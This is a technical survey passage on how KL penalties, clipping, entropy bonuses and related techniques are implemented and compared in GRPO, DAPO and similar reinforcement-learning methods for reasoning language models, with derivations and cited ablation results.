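Shah and colleagues ran the fullest test of the four combinations. They began with a toy model that writes strings of zeros and ones, small enough that they could compute the exact gradient. k1 in the reward had little bias, and both uses of k3 had a lot. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of the MATH benchmark, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1 and one update per batch. Their baseline was the mean reward of the other outputs to the same prompt. They did not divide by a standard deviation, which avoids the trouble that GRPO's standardising would cause for a penalty in the reward.

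k3 in the reward led to complete or partial collapse in both models at every β, which is what one would fear from a penalty with the wrong sign. (Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance.) k1 in the loss ought to have done nothing on average. In Qwen it did about nothing at 0.05 and 0.1, where the results matched training without any penalty, but at 0.3 and 1 training became unstable. Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1. When Shah and colleagues took four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β they tried. Noise with an average of zero is evidently not harmless.

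k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained stably. After 250 steps, the team compared them on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU benchmark, which they counted as out of domain. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored 19.06 percent higher out of domain and 6.21 percent higher in domain. These are relative gains, so a 19 percent gain on an accuracy of 50 percent would mean about 59.5 percent. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with a gain of 15.94 percent in domain and only 3.65 percent out of domain. It is hard to build a story about generalisation on two models that disagree about where the benefit lies.

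In both models and both stable configurations, a lower β gave a higher score. This complicates the comparison between configurations, because the same β doesn't restrain the model equally in both. One sums the log-ratios over a whole output, the other applies a separate pull at each token, and the pulls differ in size. If weaker restraint raises scores, the configuration that restrains the model less will look better, whether or not its gradient is correct. A fairer test would compare runs that end at the same distance from the reference model.

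Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same MATH questions and plotted training reward against the KL reached. The curves were similar for k3 in the loss and for the correct gradient, including at β = 0.001. They attribute this to the policy staying near the reference model, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. They measured training reward, not accuracy on new questions, so their result doesn't refute the gains that Shah and colleagues report. But it does make it premature to conclude that the correct gradient has a large and general advantage.

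The difference was clear when they started far from the reference model. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference, with the KL as the only objective. The correct gradient at each token steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Gradients that also accounted for later tokens did better still. A small model imitating a large one often writes tokens to which the large one assigns low probability. This is the case in the third column of the table, and k3's weak pull there may partly explain its lack of progress.

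Tang and Munos also checked where training settles, in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. The correct gradient approached the older recipe's ideal optimum. k3 in the loss went instead to the optimum of the forward KL problem:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same form as the stationary policy that Vojnovic and Yun derived for GRPO.

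Two smaller experiments are consistent with this account. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for about 200 steps with β = 0.5, far above the usual values. The run with k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from the run without a penalty. k3 in the loss constrained the policy, but less tightly than a version with the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues measured divergence and entropy during the Qwen runs. Forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as the derivation predicts, and entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. They acknowledge that neither measurement explains why k1 in the reward scored better.

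They also tried to separate the correctness of the gradient from the choice of estimator. The reward and the loss each supply one of the two terms in the product rule, so putting the same estimator in both gives the correct gradient for either k1 or k3. (In the two-token example, k3's terms of −0.202 and 0.400 add up to 0.198.) In 150-step runs of Qwen at β = 0.1, k3 in both places did best out of domain, and k1 in the reward did best in domain. All the versions with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone. This is the paper's best evidence that the gradient matters, because k3 does well once the missing term is restored.

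Even a correct KL penalty may be worse than none. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on CodeIO, a task of predicting a program's outputs from its inputs or the reverse. The run without a KL term did better than all the runs with one, which used β = 0.1.

### When the batches are old

That result changed when training became asynchronous. In an asynchronous setup, some machines generate outputs while others update the policy, without waiting for each other. This saves time, but the policy learns from outputs that an older version of it generated. Shah and colleagues ran two such experiments with a KL coefficient of only 0.005 and an asynchrony level of 10, so the outputs could lag the policy by about ten updates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

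Training became unstable without a KL term. Using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss prevented this, but using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward did not. On the Qwen2.5-7B evaluations, k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that none of the four combinations gives a correct gradient for whole outputs in this setting, because all of them lack the full correction for old data. The stabilising effect therefore doesn't require an exact gradient, and one that points in roughly the right direction seems to be enough. This is also the clearest case in their study where a penalty helped, and a tiny coefficient was sufficient.

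### Corrected terms

The repair that Zhang and colleagues propose looks almost too small to matter. They multiply GRPO's k3 by the missing ratio ρ. By the product rule,

$$\nabla(\rho\,k_3)=\rho\Big(k_3+1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\Big)\nabla\log\pi=\rho\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi$$

The troublesome ratio π_ref/π cancels, leaving the log-ratio, the same weight that k1 has in the reward. The repair works even with a single update per batch, when ρ equals 1 for every token. Because ρ still depends on the policy's parameters, multiplying by it changes the term's gradient but not its value. In the two-token example, the 0.400 becomes 0.198.

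Zhang and colleagues report scores up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO's on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Their method also changes the clipping and periodically updates the reference model, so we can't tell from these scores how much the corrected KL term contributes. They agree with Tang and Munos about the gradient that GRPO follows, but not about how to regard plain k3. Zhang and colleagues identify it with the "unnormalised" KL, which generalises KL to quantities that need not sum to one. They treat it as one legitimate design among several, while Tang and Munos call differentiating it a bug.

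DeepSeek has since adopted the same fix. Much like Liu and colleagues, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argues that the old term gives a sampled token unbounded weight when that token has become far less probable than in the reference model, and that the resulting noisy updates accumulate and degrade the outputs. The report describes the new gradient as unbiased, which is true for each token taken separately, but the term still leaves out a token's effect on the text that follows.

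DeepSeek doesn't report a run that isolates the effect of this change. In the same passage, it says that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. The report's formula for the advantage also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weighted against the raw reward again, so a given β isn't directly comparable with the 0.04 used in the original GRPO.

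Another repair uses the k2 estimator, which is half the square of the log-ratio. It is a biased estimate of KL, averaging 0.285 in the example with 0.9 and 0.1, where the true value is 0.368. But its derivative is the log-ratio times the score, which gives the correct KL gradient on average for a fresh batch. (k1 in the loss averages to the true KL, but its gradient is useless.) Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same average gradient when a whole response is treated as a single action. Applied token by token, k2 again misses the effect on later text.

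*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid called k3+, which reports k3's value but uses k2's gradient, so both the monitored value and the gradient are correct. On batches sampled from an earlier version of the policy, k2 is also biased, though generally less than k1 or k3. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The log-ratio in this method covers the whole output, so k3's exponential can become enormous. In tests on Sudoku, the choice of estimator was crucial for stable learning.

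### "With KL" and "without KL"

Many papers compare a run "with KL" to a run "without KL" and draw a conclusion about the penalty in general, but "with KL" can mean at least four different terms. If the code puts k1 in the loss, the term only adds noise, so a finding that "KL made no difference" is to be expected. If the code puts k3 in the reward, a finding that "KL hurt training" is about a term that can push the policy away from the reference model. The usual GRPO setting, k3 in the loss, tests a noisy estimate of the forward KL's gradient. Only k1 in the reward or one of the corrected terms tests the penalty that the older papers describe.

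*What Broke & Why* therefore recommends that researchers report with every result which KL estimator they used and where they placed it, and that they put the KL in the reward until libraries adopt the importance-sampled version of k3. Putting the KL in the reward needs care in GRPO, because the standardising step would also rescale the penalty. Reports should also give the KL reached, since the same β can keep one run close to the reference model and let another move far from it. *What Broke & Why* also notes that the same recipe gives different numbers in TRL, veRL and Open-R1, because their defaults average the loss over tokens in different ways.

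Recipes that dropped the penalty were nearly always compared with training that had k3 in the loss. If accuracy rises when a team sets β to zero in GRPO, the team has shown that its model did better without that term at that strength. A reverse KL penalty with the correct gradient, and a coefficient chosen for it, might not have lowered accuracy in the same way.

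## What did DAPO remove, and what did it add?

DAPO, short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, is a widely used version of GRPO with no KL penalty. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent on AIME 2024 for a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reached only 30 percent with ordinary GRPO. They blamed entropy collapse, noisy rewards and unstable training, and *DAPO* presents four techniques to address these problems. The paper discusses dropping the KL penalty separately from these techniques, in one paragraph of its background section.

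### The objective

DAPO samples a group of G outputs for each question, computes advantages as GRPO does, and maximises

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\right]$$

on the condition that the group contains at least one correct output and at least one wrong one.

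DAPO removes GRPO's last term, the KL penalty −βk, so its objective depends on the current policy, the rollout policy and the reward, but not on the model from which training started. It also gives the clipping separate lower and upper limits, and averages over all the tokens in the group at once instead of averaging within each output first.

The released software matches the formula. The team built DAPO on verl, an open-source training library, and the guide to DAPO by verl (2025) turns off the switches for KL in the reward and in the loss. *DAPO代码实现浅析*, a Chinese-language walkthrough, reproduces code that loads a reference model only if one of those switches is on, so a DAPO run does not need a frozen copy of the model in memory.

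### Two arguments for dropping the penalty

Yu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from the initial model. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from that starting point, so they conclude that "this restriction is not necessary". The argument is thin because it only gives a reason to avoid a strong penalty, and a weak one might still prevent drift that earns no reward. DeepSeek had the same worry about long training runs, but kept a small penalty and reset the reference model every 400 steps. The DAPO paper does not compare the two approaches.

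The paper deals with reward hacking separately, by replacing the reward model with a rule. An output gets +1 if its final answer is equivalent to the known answer and −1 otherwise. After standardising, these rewards produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. To avoid errors in parsing formulas, the team had a language model rewrite the training questions so that every answer is an integer. For example, one question originally had the answer 11 − 2√6. The rewritten version says that the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19.

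An integer is easy to check, but rewriting the answer as one loses information. A model that wrongly arrived at 10 − 3√6 would also report 19 and earn the full reward. So a rule can reward a mistake even when the policy is not exploiting the rule.

Four days after DAPO's release in March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, made a different case for setting β to zero. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes GRPO's divisions by output length and by the group's standard deviation. They say the first favours short outputs among the correct ones and long outputs among the wrong ones. The second gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

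"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" argues that a rule that checks answers, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model. Removing the KL penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use.

This argument is better than DAPO's because it addresses one purpose of the penalty, though only one. A rule that checks only final answers stays accurate however strangely the policy writes, but it doesn't reward fluent reasoning, variety among correct solutions, or abilities that the training questions never use. If the penalty was protecting any of these, a more accurate reward does not replace that protection.

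Liu, Chen and colleagues also suggest that removing the penalty may improve performance, but they cite another project for this and assume β = 0 throughout their own paper. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs, which shows that training without the penalty can work but not what the penalty would have changed.

### No entropy bonus

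DAPO's loss has no entropy term, although people often say that an entropy bonus replaced the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues plot entropy throughout training and use it to judge whether a run is healthy.

The documentation of the released code agrees. verl's *Recipe* (2025) covers the settings for the clip limits, the filtering of groups, the averaging of the loss and the length penalty, and lists no entropy coefficient. The library's guide to DAPO, which sets out to explain every parameter in the objective, lists none either. (The final word on any single run is its launch script, since a library can also apply defaults that its documentation leaves out.)

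DAPO's best-known change, a wider clipping range, was designed to keep entropy up, so it is easy to mistake for an entropy bonus. Wider clipping lets the existing gradient raise a token's probability further before clipping stops it, so an unlikely token benefits only when it appears in an output that scored above its group's average. An entropy bonus adds a separate gradient that spreads out the policy's probabilities whether or not this earns any reward.

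Yu and colleagues found that a slow rise in entropy went with better performance. But they associate very high entropy with gibberish and repetition, and one of their other changes lowers entropy.

### Clip-Higher

DAPO reports that entropy fell quickly in its first runs with PPO and GRPO, and that the outputs in some groups became almost identical. Identical outputs earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. DAPO suggests that the upper clipping limit caused the fall in entropy.

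With the usual ε of 0.2, a token that has probability 0.01 under the rollout policy can rise to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above 1, so clipping never restricts its rise. Likely tokens can therefore become nearly certain while unlikely ones rise slowly. In the DAPO runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. This is partly because tokens above 0.83 can't reach the limit, but such a low average still suggests that the limit mostly restricted unlikely tokens.

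Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128, instead of 0.012, in one rollout step (one round of sampling and the updates that follow it). This small difference compounds over steps. Rising from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, takes at least 22 rollout steps if each multiplies the probability by at most 1.2, and at least 16 if the limit is 1.28.

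This small change may matter because of how the upper and lower limits combine. Under the old limits, a token whose probability rises as far as it can in one step and falls as far as it can in the next ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its original probability. Under Clip-Higher it ends at 1.28 × 0.8 ≈ 1.02, so the limits now slightly favour rises over falls. Yu and colleagues don't make this calculation. They say they left the lower limit alone because loosening it would let probabilities fall toward zero and shrink the range of outputs that the policy can sample. Their plots show higher entropy with Clip-Higher than without it.

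### How much does clipping restrain?

Clip-Higher loosens a limit on policy updates, so it does not replace the KL penalty. The library's guide describes its purpose as preventing "overly large policy updates", but raising the upper clipping limit allows larger updates.

Clipping also doesn't limit total drift from the original model, because it is measured against the rollout policy, which DAPO replaces at every rollout step. A token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.5 over 16 steps while staying within the limit at each step. A penalty based on the original model would then include a log-ratio of log 50, or about 3.9 nats, each time the policy used that token.

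Even within one rollout step, clipping doesn't strictly keep a token's ratio within the limit. It removes the token's gradient only after the ratio has crossed the limit, so a large enough update can carry the ratio well past it. Clipping doesn't then pull the ratio back, as a KL penalty would, and the gradients of other tokens can still change the ratio because they update the same network.

In each rollout step, DAPO samples 16 outputs for each of 512 questions, or 8,192 in all. It then makes 16 updates on 512 outputs each, so each output is used once. When an output is used, its tokens' ratios differ from 1 only because earlier updates on other outputs have changed the policy. Clipping determines whether a token can add to a change that has already happened. The figures of 22 and 16 steps therefore assume that the clipping limits hold exactly, which a real network doesn't guarantee.

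The optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the network, weakens the limit further. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, ACL 2026) analyses AdamW, the optimizer that DAPO uses. AdamW moves the network along a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum. At a typical setting, each new average keeps 90 percent of the previous one, so the policy keeps moving in the same direction even if clipping reduces the current gradient to zero.

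AdamW also divides each update by a running measure of gradient size, which shrinks too and partly offsets the decay. With common settings, the first update after the gradient vanishes is about 92 percent as large as the last one before, and the fifth is about two thirds as large. With sixteen updates per rollout step, these can add up. The calculation assumes that the whole gradient from the advantages vanishes, but in a real batch clipping removes the gradient from only some tokens. It therefore shows how the overshoot can arise but doesn't predict its size in a DAPO run.

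Momentum is not necessarily harmful, either. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model with exact gradients that more momentum speeds up learning, as long as it isn't enough to make the policy overshoot the optimum. When they raised AdamW's momentum coefficient above its conventional value for Qwen2.5-32B, mean validation accuracy rose by nearly 2 percentage points. Crossing the clipping limit is a problem only if the limit was set correctly, and nobody has shown that 1.28 is the right value. Fontana and colleagues themselves point out that GRPO-style training also converges with one update per batch, when clipping has no effect, and they suggest that future work could try omitting clipping.

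Their paper also describes a side effect of setting β to zero. AdamW divides by the size of recent gradients, so without a KL term, rescaling every reward leaves the updates almost unchanged, even in methods such as Dr. GRPO that don't standardise rewards. Teams that kept the KL term in such a method would have to retune β whenever they rescaled the reward.

### The other three changes

**Dynamic sampling** discards questions for which every output in the group is correct or every output is wrong, because all the advantages in such a group are zero. As training goes on, the model answers more questions correctly in every output, so the useful part of each batch shrinks and the gradient becomes noisier. DAPO keeps drawing new questions until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. The example configuration in verl's recipe draws 1,536 questions at a time to fill a batch of 512. Yu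 and colleagues report that the extra sampling barely affected total training time, because the model needed fewer steps.

Because DAPO has no KL penalty, a group with identical rewards would contribute nothing to the update, so the filter loses no signal by discarding it. In GRPO, such a group still pulls the model toward the reference model through the penalty. Anyone who adds a KL term back to DAPO and keeps the filter will therefore lose that pull from the discarded groups.

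Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that the filter makes learning from hard questions less efficient. If the policy solves a question one time in ten and each group contains 16 outputs, filtering makes the average penalty on a wrong output 1.26 times larger and hardly changes the average advantage of a correct one. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong outputs it has seen instead of learning from its rare successes. This explanation is questionable, because the filter doesn't change any advantage in the groups it keeps. The average penalty rises only because it no longer includes the dropped groups, whose advantages are all zero. Their remedy, doubling the advantages of correct outputs on questions that the policy mostly fails, still raised average accuracy by about 5 percent over DAPO and two other methods, on two Qwen3 base models.

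**The token-level loss** gives every token in a group the same weight. GRPO instead gives every output the same weight, so if one output has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the long one counts a ninth as much as each token in the short one. DAPO reports that very long outputs often contained gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO's averaging penalised too weakly, and that both entropy and length grew to unhealthy levels. The token-level loss therefore restrains entropy, whereas Clip-Higher raises it.

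**Overlong reward shaping** changes the reward for outputs that run into the length limit. By default, cut-off outputs received a bad reward, which punished some sound reasoning merely for being long. Leaving these outputs out of the loss, which DAPO calls overlong filtering, made training much more stable. DAPO also introduced a gradual penalty. Outputs of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and the deduction then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens thus gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

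### What the ablation measured

Yu and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at the whole set. All runs started from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Configuration (each row adds to the one above) | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Token-level loss | 42 |
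| Dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

The full recipe beat DeepSeek's 47 percent with half as many training steps, a strong result for an open recipe in March 2025. The contributions of the individual changes are less certain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 2 points from Clip-Higher are less than the 3.3 points for a single problem. The table also gives only one score per row and doesn't show how much scores would vary across repeated training runs.

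Later runs by verl's developers suggest that the gains from DAPO's techniques differ a good deal from those in the paper. verl's recipe page reports 52 percent accuracy for full DAPO, 50 percent without dynamic sampling, and 44 percent without dynamic sampling or the token-level loss. In these runs dynamic sampling added 2 points, compared with 8 in the paper, and the token-level loss added 6, compared with 1. The 44 percent run used different chips and software versions, which may account for some of the gap. Gan and colleagues rely on the paper's original table when they call dynamic sampling the largest contributor to DAPO's accuracy.

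According to the same page, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, did not use overlong filtering, because it overlaps with the gradual length penalty. So the last row of the table is not simply the sum of the rows above it.

No row of the table isolates the effect of removing the KL penalty. The first row is "naive GRPO", which the paper defines with a KL term, and the last is DAPO, which has none. The paper doesn't specify whether the baseline already lacked the penalty or whether it was dropped along with one of the other changes. Either way, the 20-point gain can't be credited to its removal. A model trained with DAPO reached 50 percent on AIME 2024 without a KL penalty, but the paper doesn't report a result for the same recipe with one.

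## What other methods limit drift or keep entropy up without a fixed reference penalty?

DAPO's only explicit restraint on the policy is clipping, which measures change from a rollout policy that is replaced every round. Other methods control the policy's entropy, limit its distance from the rollout policy using a different measure, or limit its distance from a reference model that is updated during training. Some recent methods keep the fixed reference but use a distance measure other than KL. Only a fixed reference directly restrains total drift from the starting model, though some of the other methods reduce it as a side effect.

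### Entropy bonuses

The most direct way to stop entropy from collapsing is to reward high entropy. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes open reasoning models that Skywork AI trained with an entropy bonus, starting from smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training objective has no KL term. It averages GRPO's clipped terms over all the tokens in the batch and adds α times the average entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities. Unlike Clip-Higher, this bonus acts at every position, whether the output was right or wrong.

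α is hard to choose. Starting from a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues tried five constant values. At 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero. At the other four, from 0.0005 to 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. In two other runs with α = 0.001 that differed only in the set of mathematics problems used, entropy fell steadily in one and rose steadily in the other.

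Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, report a similar sweep in which values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005, which had destroyed the model in the Skywork sweep, held entropy steady here but did not improve accuracy over their other baselines.

He and colleagues therefore adjust α during training. At step k they measure the policy's entropy e, compare it with a target, and apply

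$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k&\text{if }e_k\le e_{\text{target}}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\Delta&\text{if }e_k<e_{\text{target}}\\c_k-\Delta&\text{if }e_k>e_{\text{target}}\end{cases}$$

with c starting at 0, a target of 0.2 nats and Δ = 0.005. An entropy of 0.2 nats is that of a choice among about 1.2 equally likely tokens. If entropy stays below the target, α rises through 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015 until the bonus pushes it back up, and the bonus then switches off at once. The switch matters, because a single increment is as large as a constant coefficient that made entropy explode. (As published, the rule also lets c fall below zero while entropy is high. An implementation needs a floor at zero, or the term would at first penalise entropy when it later dropped too low.)

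The target entropy is also a guess. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a version that sets the target to the model's entropy before training, which was 0.3657 on a sample of 1,000 training prompts.

Adaptive control prevented collapse and raised test accuracy in a run with four updates per batch, but entropy remained unstable. He and colleagues advise against using adaptive control with that many updates. They suspect that the bonus, which covers the whole vocabulary, raises the probability of many "unintended tokens".

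The gradient of entropy makes this plausible. For a token with probability p, the gradient with respect to its logit is −p(log p + H), where H is the entropy at that position. This is positive for every token with probability below e^(−H), even one that makes no sense in context. Suppose the policy gives 0.9 to one sensible token and 0.09 to another, and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among 100,000 nonsense tokens. H is then 0.47. Raising the logit of the second sensible token increases entropy at a rate of 0.174. Raising all the nonsense logits together increases it at a rate of 0.156, almost as much, though the nonsense tokens have only a ninth of that token's probability in total. The gradient for each nonsense token is tiny, but a network can raise all their logits at once because they depend on shared parameters.

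The problem is worse in long outputs. If nonsense tokens together have a probability of 0.1 percent at each position, about 63 percent of 1,000-token outputs will contain at least one. An early example is the nonsense that Ziegler and colleagues got when they used an entropy bonus without a KL penalty.

The Skywork experiments also suggest that making only one update per batch can keep entropy up without an extra term. With one update and no entropy bonus, entropy declined slowly and accuracy kept improving. With two or four updates, entropy fell to very small values within a few steps and accuracy stalled. Sampling four times as many prompts per round did not help as long as the number of updates stayed at four. Raising the upper clipping limit to 0.25 or 0.265 prevented the collapse, but at DAPO's 0.28 entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve. For their final 7- and 32-billion-parameter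 models, He and colleagues used one update per batch together with adaptive control.

Holding entropy steady does not keep the model near its starting point. If the starting model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training swaps them, the entropy is unchanged, but the KL from the starting model is 1.76 nats.

### The relation between entropy and reward

Much of the interest in entropy comes from a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to their training runs:

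$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

R is accuracy on validation problems, H is the policy's average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, for example, accuracy is 6 percent at an entropy of 1, 27 percent at 0.5, 38 percent at 0.1 and 40 percent at zero. The formula implies that accuracy peaks at b − a, when entropy is zero.

The runs covered 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. None used a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, the formula fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. Replacing GRPO with either of two other algorithms did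 not change the curve.

This is useful for forecasting, but it is weaker evidence that low entropy causes the plateau. In a run without measures to keep entropy up, entropy falls steadily while accuracy rises steadily, and a curve with two free constants can fit many such pairs of trends. A model that has learned all it can from its training problems would also end up with low entropy and flat accuracy. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since work with other models or with data from other policies found different patterns.

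A later comparison is evidence against using entropy as a target in itself. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the methods' accuracy rankings did not follow their entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still finished at 61 and 71 percent on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark. The best method also depended on model size and the measure of performance.

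### Limits on a few tokens

Cui and colleagues went on to ask which tokens make entropy fall. For a small update with step size η, they use the approximation

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\,A(y)\big)$$

This form holds for the natural policy gradient, a variant that accounts for how each parameter affects the output distribution. For the ordinary policy gradient, π(y)A(y) replaces A(y). In both cases, entropy tends to fall when probable tokens have higher advantages than improbable ones, and to rise when they have lower ones. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, the measured covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy.

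To find the tokens responsible, they give each sampled token a score, the product of two differences:

$$c_i=\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big)$$

The bars denote averages over the batch. At the first training step, the score averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02 percent.

Cui and colleagues propose two ways of restraining the outliers. Clip-Cov selects a random 0.02 percent of tokens from those with scores between 1 and 5 and sets their gradients to zero. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores, 0.2 percent of them for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02 percent for the 32-billion one, and penalises their divergence from the rollout policy:

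$$L_t=\rho_tA_t-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{rollout}}\,\|\,\pi)\quad\text{for selected tokens},\qquad L_t=\rho_tA_t\quad\text{for the rest}$$

Here β is 1, far above the usual coefficients for a reference penalty, but the term applies to only a few tokens and resets every round. It also has no effect on the first update of a round, when the policy and the rollout policy are identical. The formula does not clip the remaining tokens.

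The most extreme scores in Cui and colleagues' study must belong mostly to improbable tokens in outputs that did worse than their group. Training makes these tokens rarer still. Cui and colleagues mainly describe a different problem, in which confident tokens in successful outputs become still more confident. In a group of 8 outputs with right-or-wrong rewards, no advantage exceeds about 2.65 in size, so a score of 5.65 needs a log-probability at least 2.1 away from the average. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so a token can be that far above the average only if the policy's entropy is above roughly 2.1 nats. The other entropies reported in these studies are mostly well below 1, so most tokens with such scores must be far below the average.

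That reading fits an experiment in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The lower clipping limit stops probabilities from falling too fast. Removing it reduced entropy, while removing the upper limit increased entropy. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov may therefore act partly like a stricter lower limit for a few selected tokens.

Both methods beat GRPO and Clip-Higher in the original tests, which used DAPO's training problems and eight updates per batch:

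| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-32B, average of seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

Clip-Higher raised entropy early, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined. The comparison used only DAPO's limit of 0.28, which was too high in the Skywork runs as well, so a lower limit might have closed some of the gap.

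Later results with Clip-Cov are mixed. *What Broke & Why* describes a run on an agentic task where other attempts to control entropy had failed, but with Clip-Cov entropy settled gradually from about 0.73 to 0.64. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov gave the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters but failed at 7 billion, where accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 as outputs ran to the length limit and stopped giving a final answer in the required box.

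Around that failure, most groups contained no correct output, so their advantages were zero, Clip-Cov had no tokens to restrain, and there was almost no gradient to bring the policy back. GRPO's KL term would still have pulled the policy toward the reference model in such groups, though it is unknown whether a small coefficient would have been enough. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov can slow the loss of entropy, but neither measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

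### Distance from the rollout policy

Ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO looks at one token at a time. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, applies the limit to the whole output. It computes

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

and puts s into the usual clipped objective in place of the token ratios. The exponent makes s the geometric mean of those ratios, so its limits have to be very narrow. Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond KL Divergence*, ran GSPO with a lower limit of 1 − 0.0003 and an upper one of 1 + 0.0004. For an output of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit still lets the probability of the whole output rise by a factor of about 1.5, and for 10,000 tokens by a factor of about 55. One token can change a great deal if others offset it or if the output is long.

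When s crosses the relevant limit, the whole output contributes no gradient. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (GMPO), consider this too aggressive because it discards useful signals from the rest of the output. GMPO keeps the geometric mean but first clips each token's ratio to between e^(−0.4) and e^(0.4), or about 0.67 and 1.49. Without clipping, the two objectives are the same.

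The geometric mean dampens outliers. If an output has four tokens with ratios 1, 1, 1 and 16, GRPO without clipping gives the last token's gradient a weight of 16, while the geometric mean gives all four a weight of 2.

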